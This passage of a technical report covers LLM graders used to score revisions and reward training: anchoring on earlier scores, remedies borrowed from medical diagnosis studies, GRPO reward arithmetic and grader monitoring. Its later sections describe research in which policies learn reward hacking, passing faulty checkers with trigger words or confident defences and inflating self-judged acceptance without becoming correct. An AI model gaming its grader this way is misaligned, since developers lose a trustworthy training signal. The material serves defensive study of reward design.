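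| Does not see | Scores, attempt number, earlier verdicts | Anything from earlier rounds |
| Returns | "Done", "not done" or "unclear" for each change, with a quotation | A score |

The list should state each change as a plain instruction, such as "add a figure for peak-demand fees". A sentence like "the draft failed because it had no figure for fees" would reveal the old verdict. Ordinary software then combines the results, for example by releasing a draft only if it passes on quality and contains every mandatory change.

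Separating the calls also protects against bad requests. In Tanveer's experiment, a reviewer's false objection led the policy to abandon a correct answer. A change check would show that the policy had responded to the objection, while a competent blind grader would mark the answer wrong. Completed changes should never add points to the quality score. The policy also needs a way to decline a request and give its reasons, which a fresh grader or a person can assess.

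This split also appears untested. It is unnecessary when every requested change follows from the rubric, as in Nowicki and Bhat's brief on fast charging, because the blind grader already checks for those changes.

### Scored examples as a deliberate anchor

Scored examples of other work can stay in the prompt when the old score is removed. Unlike the old score, they contain no judgment of the draft being graded, and the grader can compare every draft with the same examples.

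*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, published in April 2026, measured how much such examples help. The example was a scored answer to a different question. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each of about 1,700 questions, and its grading of a question counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy with one call per answer | Accuracy with eight calls averaged |
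|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good example | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Example from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| One-sentence criterion, no example | 74.7% | 83.6% |

The examples gave small gains with a single call, most of them within the margin of error of about two points. When eight calls were averaged, the examples added nothing. The researchers attribute this to both methods reducing noise, most of which averaging had already removed. One sentence about what to look for helped more than any example and still helped after averaging.

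However, this test measures only how well the grader ranks answers. The grader scored all four answers to a question with the same example in the prompt, so an example that lowered every score by half a point would not have changed the winner. That may be why a bad example did no harm here, although Li and colleagues found that imperfect reference answers pulled scores towards those answers' own scores. If drafts needed a score of 4.0 to pass, the same half-point drop would make good drafts fail.

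Developers who use a pass mark should therefore keep the same examples in every round, since changing them could move the whole scale. Trusted human scores for the examples are also better than a single score from the grader, which may be wrong. To check whether the examples bias the grader, the developer can score a few dozen drafts with one set of examples, then score the same drafts with a set of different quality. If the scores move towards those of the new examples by more than they normally vary between runs, the examples are biasing the grader.

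## Asking for a second look, a structured argument or more knowledge

Hiding an earlier score doesn't help a grader that misinterprets the draft, because a new call will probably repeat the mistake. Medical researchers have tried two kinds of remedy for doctors in a similar position. Some change how doctors think, by asking them to re-examine the case or argue both sides, and others supply knowledge the doctors lack.

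### Deliberate reflection

Deliberate reflection is a fixed routine for questioning a diagnosis. According to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, two reviews found it to be among the most consistently successful ways of making diagnoses more accurate. The doctor takes four steps:

1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and the findings one would expect if it were right but that are missing.
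3. Name some alternative diagnoses and make the same three lists for each.
4. Rank all the diagnoses and choose a final one.

In Meyer and colleagues' simulated heart attack, a student who suspected a blood clot would have had to write down the signs against it, such as pain spreading to the left elbow. Alternative diagnoses matter because doctors are less likely to reach a diagnosis they considered late or not at all, even when new findings support it. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* makes this point.

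*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010) tested whether the routine counters availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. At a Rotterdam hospital, 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then gave their first impressions of eight new cases, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different cause. Finally, they diagnosed those four again, using reflection.

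| Average score out of 4 | Other new cases | Look-alikes, first impression | Look-alikes, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alikes, as availability bias predicts, and reflection recovered three quarters of the difference. The first-year residents did better on them, so a recent similar case can also help. Nobody took an ordinary second look without the routine, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the routine.

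Other results are less favourable. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection did not always correct errors caused by availability bias. When Lambe and colleagues guided students through a similar exercise, it backfired more often than it corrected errors. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, reflection helped students diagnose skin lesions but hardly changed their confidence, which remained a poor indicator of whether they were right.

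### Whether the kind of second look matters

Deliberate reflection combines several tasks, any of which might account for most of its effect. Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020), in *Think Twice*, compared some of them in a randomised experiment with 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss board examination in internal medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight difficult written cases as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy, and returned to each case before giving a final diagnosis. The instructions for the second look differed between groups.

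| Task during the second look | Accuracy of first diagnosis (0 to 1) | Accuracy of final diagnosis | Seconds on the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular task | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 |
| List findings in favour | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 |
| List findings against | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 |
| All physicians | 0.22 | 0.26 | 108 |

Accuracy rose overall (p < 0.001), and the gains did not differ significantly between groups. Mamede and colleagues conclude that simply returning to the case was enough. But the group that did only this gained 0.02, and with about 40 physicians in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The largest gain followed a search for supporting evidence, although such a search might be expected to entrench the first diagnosis.

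Every group took a second look. Because the physicians hurried their first diagnoses, the improvement may have come from the extra time rather than from reconsidering. A group that spent the same total time on one slower diagnosis would have tested this. Mamede and colleagues also report that the full routine, which takes five to seven minutes a case, raised accuracy by a relative 40% or more (from 0.30 to 0.42, for example) in earlier studies of complex cases.

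A second look helps much more when it comes with new information. Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, asked nine kidney specialists and six trainees for a first diagnosis from only each patient's main complaint and background. They then gave the participants the remaining findings and instructions for analysing them. Accuracy rose from 35% to about 67%, and 96% of the changes were corrections. These figures imply that the participants corrected about half of their wrong diagnoses and overturned only 4% of their right ones. However, no group received the findings without the instructions, so the new findings could explain the whole improvement.

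Doctors rarely change their diagnoses when they can choose whether to review them. When 47 residents in Hamilton, Ontario, could revise any of their diagnoses of 16 written cases, they changed only 8%, and their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. A developer can avoid part of this problem by automatically prompting the grader to review every verdict, but the grader may still miss its mistakes.

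Reasoning aids that clinicians use while making a diagnosis have a small average benefit. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 studies with 2,732 participants. Without three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, the average gain in accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29). With a gain of that size, an average doctor using a tool would do better than about 58% of doctors without one. The analysis did not identify any type of tool or user with a larger benefit.

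### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why doctors make diagnostic errors, and therefore about which remedies should work. Both sides distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking.

One side blames unchecked intuition for diagnostic errors. *Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes debiasing as deliberately breaking away from intuition to verify its conclusions through analysis. Medical schools still teach this view. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new emergency doctors by Ginsburg (2025), attributes medical errors largely to faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge. Ginsburg considers the research on bias training mixed but favourable on balance.

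On the other side of the debate, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that both fast and slow thinking produce errors, and that the underlying problem is a failure to access the right knowledge. On this view, a doctor who doesn't know which finding separates two diseases will gain little from thinking about them longer.

If biased reasoning causes most diagnostic errors, training doctors to recognise biases should reduce errors across many diseases, including ones the course never mentioned. If missing knowledge is the main cause, such training should achieve little, while teaching doctors about particular diseases should reduce errors on those diseases only. Most of the trials of bias training described earlier found no measurable improvement in diagnosis, which favours the missing-knowledge explanation.

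Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tested the second prediction with 91 residents in Brazil. In a two-hour exercise, the residents compared diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. They listed the findings that distinguish one disease from another, then checked their lists against experts' lists. A week later, they saw a case of either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or hepatitis, which causes jaundice. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six had other causes.

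Each resident had trained on one group of diseases and had just seen a misleading case from either that group or the other. The results below are arranged accordingly.

| Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | After a misleading case | Without a misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Not trained on this group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The misleading case lowered accuracy by 0.12 without the relevant training and by almost nothing with it. After a misleading case, accuracy was 0.16 higher with training than without it (95% interval 0.05 to 0.27). When there was no misleading case, accuracy was 0.05 higher with training, a difference that could be due to chance.

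These results partly support both sides. The misleading case did cause errors, so the bias was real, but specific knowledge protected against it. As the knowledge side predicts, this protection did not extend to the other group of diseases. Mamede, who had earlier written about debiasing with Croskerry, and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on teaching knowledge. But the trial did not compare the two remedies directly, because no group received bias training instead. It also tested only one bias, one week after the training.

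The dispute is hard to settle by reviewing real diagnostic errors. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), which disagrees with Norman's emphasis on knowledge, notes that clinicians reason quickly, rarely record the steps and may not be aware of them. Graders are easier to study because an auditor can give the same grader the same output with or without a misleading history, and with or without the knowledge needed to judge it.

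### Information from diagnostic software

Software can supply missing knowledge during diagnosis. Segal, Athreya and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, tested SimulConsult, a program that compares a patient's findings with the usual pattern and timing of findings in 5,405 diseases. Twenty-six clinicians each assessed eight written cases of young people with symptoms such as joint pain, rash and fever. They first listed possible diagnoses using books and web searches, then revised their lists with the program. A list counted as an error if it included neither the right diagnosis nor its general category.

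Errors fell from 58 to 32 in 208 assessments. The clinicians corrected 33 of their 58 wrong lists (57%) and introduced errors into 7 of the 150 correct ones (about 5%). The successful final lists were shorter on average than the original ones, so the clinicians did not improve by listing more possibilities.

Most of the benefit came from the two hardest cases. Clinicians initially missed the diagnosis in 34 of 52 assessments of these cases, and the program helped them fix 18 errors while introducing only one. In the other six cases, they fixed 15 errors and introduced six. Developers can expect a similar pattern with graders. Extra information can help most on outputs that the grader often misjudges, and it has more chances to introduce errors on outputs that the grader already judges well.

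Segal and colleagues found that the seven new errors arose when clinicians left out findings, misread them, entered details that were not in the case, or rejected a diagnosis that the program ranked highly. Two of the 26 clinicians made no corrections and accounted for two of the new errors.

The study had no group that took a second look without the program, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. Using the program took an average of 10.9 minutes per case. Other programs have done less well. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* combined five before-and-after studies of software that suggests diagnoses and found an average gain of 0.15 standard deviations, but the value for patients was uncertain.

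### Arguments for and against before a grader's verdict

Deliberate reflection needs one change before a developer uses it with a grader. Doctors begin with a first diagnosis and can't forget it, but a grader doesn't need to see its first verdict, which could make it overconfident, as happened to the model that Kumaran and colleagues tested. The grader should therefore collect its evidence in a fresh call. For each criterion in the rubric, it would

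1. quote anything in the draft that suggests the criterion is met,
2. quote anything that suggests it is not,
3. name anything the criterion requires that is missing, and
4. give its verdict.

The third step is useful because a missing item, such as the figure for peak-demand fees in the brief on fast charging, leaves no faulty sentence for the grader to notice.

Asking for evidence on both sides should also reduce the risk of overcorrection. A grader told only to argue against a draft could reject more correct work, as happened when Jin and Chen asked for fixes.

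The evidence from graders is indirect. On the marketing messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues' step-by-step instruction made GPT-4.1 better at the task but no harder to mislead with a wrong label. Proof-Before-Preference, which fixes the evidence before any scoring, protected judges from misleading labels, though mostly on pairs of summaries with no real difference in quality.

Neither experiment tested the full routine, with arguments on both sides and a list of missing items. The evidence for it comes mainly from the trials with doctors, in which average gains were small. A developer who tries it should test it on outputs with planted omissions and on correct outputs of the same kind, and count both the grades it corrects and the grades it makes wrong. The routine also makes the answer longer on every call.

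### A second opinion from a fresh grader

Second opinions from the same model mainly reduce noise. A different model can also catch some of the first model's consistent mistakes, provided it doesn't share them.

| How the graders' errors overlap | Majority verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| Errors are unrelated | 90% |
| All three fail on the same 10% of outputs, and their other errors are unrelated | 87% |
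| All three make exactly the same errors | 80% |

The third grader is needed only when the first two disagree. If the graders' errors are unrelated, this happens on 32% of outputs, so grading takes an average of 2.3 calls per output instead of three.

Tanveer's experiment with mathematics problems provides some evidence for using a different model as the reviewer. When the policy's own model reviewed its answers, 18 of its 59 rejections were wrong. When a model from another developer reviewed them, only 1 of 28 rejections was wrong, and the policy's final accuracy was 64% instead of 58%. That difference could be due to chance, and the outside reviewer also missed more of the wrong answers. A very weak reviewer accepted almost everything and brought no improvement.

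The second grader should not see the first one's verdict, because it may repeat a mistake, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did with the classifier's labels. A system should also not automatically prefer the second verdict. If the first grader is right 90% of the time and the second 70%, always following the second lowers accuracy to 70%. When the two disagree, it is safer to ask a third grader or a person, especially since Dutta and Moharir found that disputed verdicts were more fragile.

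### Reference answers and tools

A developer can give a grader knowledge in forms such as a clearer criterion, marked examples, a correct answer or a program that checks the work. The closest equivalent to the rheumatology study is Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment with marked examples of students' chemistry answers.

| | Clinicians with diagnostic software | Grader with marked examples |
|---|---|---|
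| Right before the help | 72% | 78% |
| Wrong judgments corrected | 57% | 30% |
| Right judgments overturned | 5% | 5% |
| Right after the help | 85% | 81% |

Both kinds of help made about the same share of right judgments wrong, but the software corrected nearly twice the share of wrong ones. The tasks are too different to show which kind of help is better. The grader's accuracy rose by 3 points, but 86 of its verdicts changed.

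More specific knowledge can help even after averaging has removed most of the noise, as the one-sentence criterion did for GPT-5.4. The criterion specified what to look for, which repeated calls could not do.

A reference answer needs checking before use, because a wrong one can do more harm than none. This happened with Gozel's judge, which relied on its own faulty solution. Even a correct reference could lead a grader to reject a good answer that takes another approach, so the test set should include such answers.

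Tools that check the work directly, such as Jin and Chen's filter, have produced some of the largest gains, although a grader with weaker tests would gain less. Graders could also misuse tools as clinicians misused SimulConsult, by entering the wrong details or ignoring a correct result. Saving each tool call with its inputs and result lets an auditor tell these failures apart.

An auditor can borrow the design of the Brazilian trial to find out whether a grader mainly lacks knowledge or is mainly misled by its history. The grader judges the same outputs under four conditions: with and without a misleading earlier score, each with and without a reliable reference. If the reference improves verdicts when there is no history, the grader lacked knowledge. If the earlier score does less harm when the reference is present, the reference also protects against anchoring, and a developer who can't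 remove every trace of the history can use it to reduce the harm.

### Matching the remedy to the error

The table pairs each error with the remedy that has the strongest support so far. The figures come from different tasks and models, so they indicate that a remedy has worked in at least one setting but can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Error found in testing | Remedy to try first | Best evidence | Known cost or risk |
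|---|---|---|---|
| New scores follow the earlier score | Remove the score and the rest of the revision record | Removing a misleading detail cut doctors' errors from 90% to 30% (Arzy and colleagues) | A separate call to check requested changes |
| The grader overlooks evidence after forming an early view | Remove the misleading cue, then collect evidence before the verdict | With locked notes, 5–22% of verdicts changed after the correction of misleading labels, against 76–85% without (Tapwal and colleagues) | Longer answers, and a fault left out of the notes can't affect the score |
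| The grader gives up correct verdicts when challenged | Have a fresh grader compare the two positions side by side | Models overturned 31% of right answers this way, against 76% after a blunt contradiction (Kim and Khashabi) | An extra call, and still too many backfires for a grader that is usually right |
| The grader rejects correct work | Ask for a verdict alone, or run the proposed fix | Running fixes cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on one benchmark (Jin and Chen) | Reliable tests, and one or two more points of false acceptance on two benchmarks |
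| Scores vary between identical calls | Average several fresh calls | Eight calls raised ranking accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% (*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*) | Eight times as many calls |
| Fresh calls repeat the same mistake | Supply a clearer criterion, a checked reference or a tool | Software fixed 33 clinicians' errors and introduced 7 (Segal and colleagues), and marked examples fixed 54 of a grader's verdicts and spoiled 32 (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Preparation and checking, and harm from a wrong reference |
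| One model makes mistakes that others don't | Get a blind second opinion from a different model | 1 of 28 rejections was wrong, against 18 of 59 for the policy's own model (Tanveer) | At least one extra call, and the outside model may miss more faults |
| The grader overlooks missing content | List evidence for and against, and anything missing | Small average gains from reasoning tools in doctors (*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*) | Longer answers, and possible backfires |

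## Running the grader inside a training loop

A remedy that works on a fixed set of outputs can fail once a policy trains on the grader's scores, because the policy adapts to them. Medicine offers little guidance here, since a patient's disease doesn't adapt to the doctor's errors. In training, an error matters if it changes which outputs the policy learns to produce, and some errors, including a simple kind of anchoring, don't change this.

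### Why a shared pull cancels

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of outputs for each prompt, and the grader gives output i a reward rᵢ. The software then works out the output's advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

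Now suppose that an earlier score pulls the new ones towards it. Let r be the score without the pull, a the prior score and w the strength of the pull, between 0 and 1. The anchored score is

r′ = (1 − w)r + wa

If a and w are the same for the whole group, the pull cancels:

1. The average becomes m′ = (1 − w)m + wa.
2. Subtracting it removes the prior score, since r′ᵢ − m′ = (1 − w)(rᵢ − m).
3. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, to s′ = (1 − w)s.
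4. Dividing gives A′ᵢ = (1 − w)(rᵢ − m) / (1 − w)s = Aᵢ.

Here are four outputs with a prior score of 2.0 and a pull of 0.25.

| Output | Score without the pull | Anchored score | Advantage from either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 3.8 | +1.34 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.5 | +0.45 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.45 |
| D | 3.2 | 2.9 | −1.34 |

If a grader's error shifts every score in a group by the same amount, the error cancels and the policy learns exactly what it would have learned from the correct scores. The drop of about 0.6 points in GPT-4.1's scores for the creative-writing text would cancel if every output in the group had it. In practice, the same record affects some texts more than others, and that variation doesn't cancel.

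Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by s. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends this because the division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without the division, a shared pull leaves an advantage of (1 − w)(rᵢ − m). The policy still learns in the right direction, but prompts with a history count for less than prompts without one.

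### When anchoring reaches the policy

The proof fails in at least four situations. The table covers three of them, using the same four outputs and the same pull of 0.25.

| Output | Advantage without anchoring | Reward is pass or fail at 4.0 | Prior score is 1.0 for A and 3.0 for the others | Scores rounded to half points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.34 | 0 | +0.35 | +1.51 |
| B | +0.45 | 0 | +1.27 | +0.30 |
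| C | −0.45 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.90 |
| D | −1.34 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.90 |

Anchoring does the most damage here when the reward depends on a fixed pass mark. Without anchoring, A and B pass and get an advantage of +1, while C and D fail and get −1. Anchoring pulls A and B below the pass mark of 4.0, so all four fail, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Different prior scores within a group can reverse the order of the outputs. A is the best output, but its low prior score puts it behind B. This happens when the worse output has the higher prior score and the gap between the prior scores is more than (1 − w)/w times the gap in quality, where w is the pull toward the prior score. When w is 0.25, the threshold is three times the gap in quality.

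This can happen when a group mixes outputs from different rounds. *TAMTRL* (2026), a method for training models to compress long documents over several turns, puts the outputs from every turn into one group. Its rewards don't come from a grader that sees earlier scores, but combining this grouping with such a grader would cause the problem. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids it by comparing only replies to the same point in a conversation, all scored under the same rubric.

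Anchoring pulls scores closer together, so rounding produces ties. It narrows the gap between C and D from 0.4 points to 0.3, and both anchored scores round to 3.0. When a whole group ties, every advantage is zero. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the policy may still change then, because many training methods also pull it back towards its starting version.

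Noise matters if it enters after the pull, for example when the grader samples its final score. Quality in the example has a variance of 0.2. If noise adds 0.05, quality accounts for 80% of the variance in rewards. A pull of 0.25 shrinks the variance from quality but not the noise, so quality's share falls to 69%. With a pull of 0.5, it falls to 50%. Noise that was already in r shrinks along with the quality differences, so the pull doesn't change their ratio.

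A reward can also depend on the prior score by design. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), half of the reward is the improvement since the last round and half is the current score. A model that goes from a wrong answer to a right one earns 1, while a model that was already right and stays right earns 0.5. The prior score cancels out if the whole group started from the same answer, but otherwise the reward favours outputs that started from worse answers.

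The simplest protection is to score every output in a group without any history. If the grader needs some history, it should get the same history for every output in the group.

### Random reversals and persuasive text

The harm from over-revision also depends heavily on what triggers it. Suppose a grader passes a share t of correct outputs and a share f of faulty ones. The difference, J = t − f, measures how well it separates them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rate or Fate?* that, in a simplified model of GRPO, the policy improves when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. When they trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, the switch between improving and worsening came at J = 0, as predicted.

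If a challenge reverses each verdict with probability p, whatever the output says, correct outputs now pass at the rate

t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p = p + (1 − 2p)t

The same formula holds for f, so J is multiplied by 1 − 2p. A grader that passes 80% of correct outputs and 20% of faulty ones has a J of 0.6. Reversing a fifth of its verdicts at random lowers J to 0.36, which slows learning without changing its direction.

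*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that experiments mostly support this. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the simple model doesn't predict. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

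Errors shared by a whole group may do less harm than errors on single outputs. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed 10% of test results while training models to write code.

| Final score on held-out problems | No errors | Errors reverse a whole group | Errors reverse single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.863 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.835 |

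Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so the average advantage keeps its direction. An error on one output also distorts the mean and standard deviation used for the others. The figures for single outputs come from only one or two training runs per model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Reversals that follow persuasive text are more dangerous because the policy can learn to cause them. Suppose a confident defence of the work turns 30% of the same grader's fail verdicts into passes, whether or not the work is correct. Adding a defence then raises the pass rate from 20% to 44% for faulty outputs and from 80% to 86% for correct ones. J is still 0.42 when every output includes a defence, so the model of random errors predicts continued improvement. But on problems that the policy can't solve, it can increase its reward only by writing a better defence.

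Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that isolates this effect. Researchers trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "python", the model gave correct answers 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", used as an opening, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the policy gained too little from using it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the risk depends less on a grader's overall error rate than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

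### Shared context and self-refinement

A grader can reward the wrong things even when nobody retrains the policy. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model acted as both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. The judge could see one or three earlier rounds, including its own scores and comments. The human raters and an "offline" copy of the judge saw only one essay at a time. Three human raters scored each essay.

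With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop scored the revised essays much higher than people did, and the human scores fell in the last round. This gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. It was larger when they shared three earlier rounds instead of one. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. The problem was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

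Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge misread the rubric the same way because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the offline judge was also the same model and its scores did not climb. A judge that sees its own earlier advice may give higher scores to essays that follow it, but the experiment didn't test this. With only 23 essays, a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

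Later work suggests that removing the history helps with revision but is not enough for training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) had judges with no memory of earlier rounds give feedback on 40 research proposals over six rounds. The revisions gained 0.30 standard deviations when the same judges scored them afresh. Judges from another model family also scored 20 proposals revised without specific feedback, and feedback from a judge gave an advantage of only 0.06 standard deviations over this generic revision (95% interval −0.17 to 0.30). The policy therefore showed no sign of strongly exploiting one judge's quirks, though a small effect remains possible. The study had no version with shared context, so it can't confirm that removing the context made the difference.

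Training can teach a model to fool a judge that sees no revision history. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using each model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The judge saw only the question and the answer. After training, the main 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all agreed still passed 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance did not inflate and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

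Making the judge commit to its own answer first reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. This worked because the judge could solve about 93% of the problems. In Gozel's experiment, committing first to a wrong solution made matters worse. Zhou had kept the policy from reasoning step by step, so it failed on many problems the judge could solve. When the policy reasoned normally, the gap between acceptance and accuracy in Zhou's mathematics experiments was only about 9 to 13 percentage points, partly because the policy made fewer mistakes that could pass as correct.

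### Rubrics and reward models that change during training

As a policy improves, its outputs may all meet every criterion in the rubric. They then receive the same score, so the policy stops learning. Several recent methods address this by changing the rubric during training.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, creates new criteria by comparing the policy's latest outputs with each other. During training, the policy began adding irrelevant code to its answers, a problem the fixed rubrics did not cover. The new criteria penalised the code, and it became less common. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the policy against each other, which takes about 80 grading calls per training step, compared with 32 for a fixed rubric.

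*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a method that uses each group of outputs differently depending on how the outputs and their rewards vary. When rewards within a group differ informatively, the method trains the policy on that group. When the outputs differ but the rubric can't separate them, it trains the rubric writer. When the outputs are nearly identical, it leaves the group out of the policy update.

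A new rubric can also break the cancellation if some outputs in a group have scores from the old one. *RARE* (2026) prevents this by rescoring the same outputs under the revised rubric before it updates the policy. It also keeps the number of criteria and the maximum points constant, so rewards always run from 0 to 1. But a reward of 0.7 under a hard rubric may reflect better work than 0.8 under an easy one, so a developer can't judge progress from the training curve alone. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that criteria can drift and that rubric and policy can reinforce each other's errors.

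A reward model, which is a grader trained to predict human preferences, becomes outdated for a similar reason. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a model trained on old outputs may not be the best one for new outputs, however much old data it has. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) addresses this problem by updating the policy twice and the reward model once in each round, using comparisons between outputs from the new and old policies.

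Retraining the grader also carries a risk, because the policy's outputs become part of the grader's training data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this feedback loop. If the policy has learned to exploit the grader, and the new comparisons label newer outputs as better, retraining teaches the grader to reward the exploit. People should check a sample of these comparisons before they are used for training.

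### Replacing the grader

Developers also replace graders when a newer model comes out. Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions from three model families on up to 300 research proposals each. They found that newer graders were not generally stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed test set, but the difference on ordinary proposals could be due to chance.

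Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, and it listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. A developer who read only the explanations would have missed the failure.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new grader for three kinds of change, starting with the most serious. The last column shows how the cancellation argument applies to each.

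| What changed | Warning sign | Response | Effect on training with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell outputs apart | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed work differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new grader | Ties remove the learning signal |
| Order of outputs | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself on a repeat | Rescore with the new grader, or keep the old one | The policy learns different preferences |
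| Overall level | More than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions differ | Recalibrate using the test outputs | Cancels if one version scores the whole group |

About 24 test outputs are enough to check a grader that works normally, provided they include both sound and flawed ones. Results close to a threshold need a larger check. For example, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 12.5% of pass-or-fail decisions in the small test and on 33% in a later test with 220 proposals. Recalibration lowered the disagreement to 19%.

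The rule needs some judgment. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data. Applied literally, the ranking test also calls for rescoring in every pair for which they report repeat agreement, including the Qwen and GPT pairs that they treat mainly as changes of level. A developer should decide in advance how large a drop in agreement matters. In training, rescoring is the safer choice because the policy learns from the order within each group, and recalibration can't restore the old order.

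### A monitoring routine

Three checks in each round help show whether a rising reward comes from a better policy, a more lenient grader, or a policy that has learned to fool the grader.

1. Score a frozen reference set with the grader exactly as training uses it. Its outputs and human labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the grader or its settings.
2. Take a random sample of the policy's new outputs and score each one twice in fresh calls with no history. The difference between the two scores measures noise. The difference between their average and the score used in training measures the effect of the history.
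3. Have people judge the same sample, without seeing the grader's scores or explanations. Count how often the grader's final verdict corrects or backfires on its first, blind verdict.

The reference set can't reveal new tricks because its outputs are old. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Blind scoring can also miss new tricks, as it did in Zhou's experiment. Only the human labels on new outputs provide an independent check, though for tasks with known answers, an answer key the grader never sees can do the same job more cheaply.

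To plan the size of the reference set, suppose the developer wants to detect an average shift of 0.2 points. That is about half the drop GPT-4.1 showed when it saw a revision record. If the change in score for each output has a standard deviation of 0.8, the number needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.8 / 0.2]² ≈ 126

Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take about 502 outputs.

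This calculation covers a single test. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Dividing the 5% equally among ten planned tests keeps the overall risk at 5% or less but raises the number needed to about 213.

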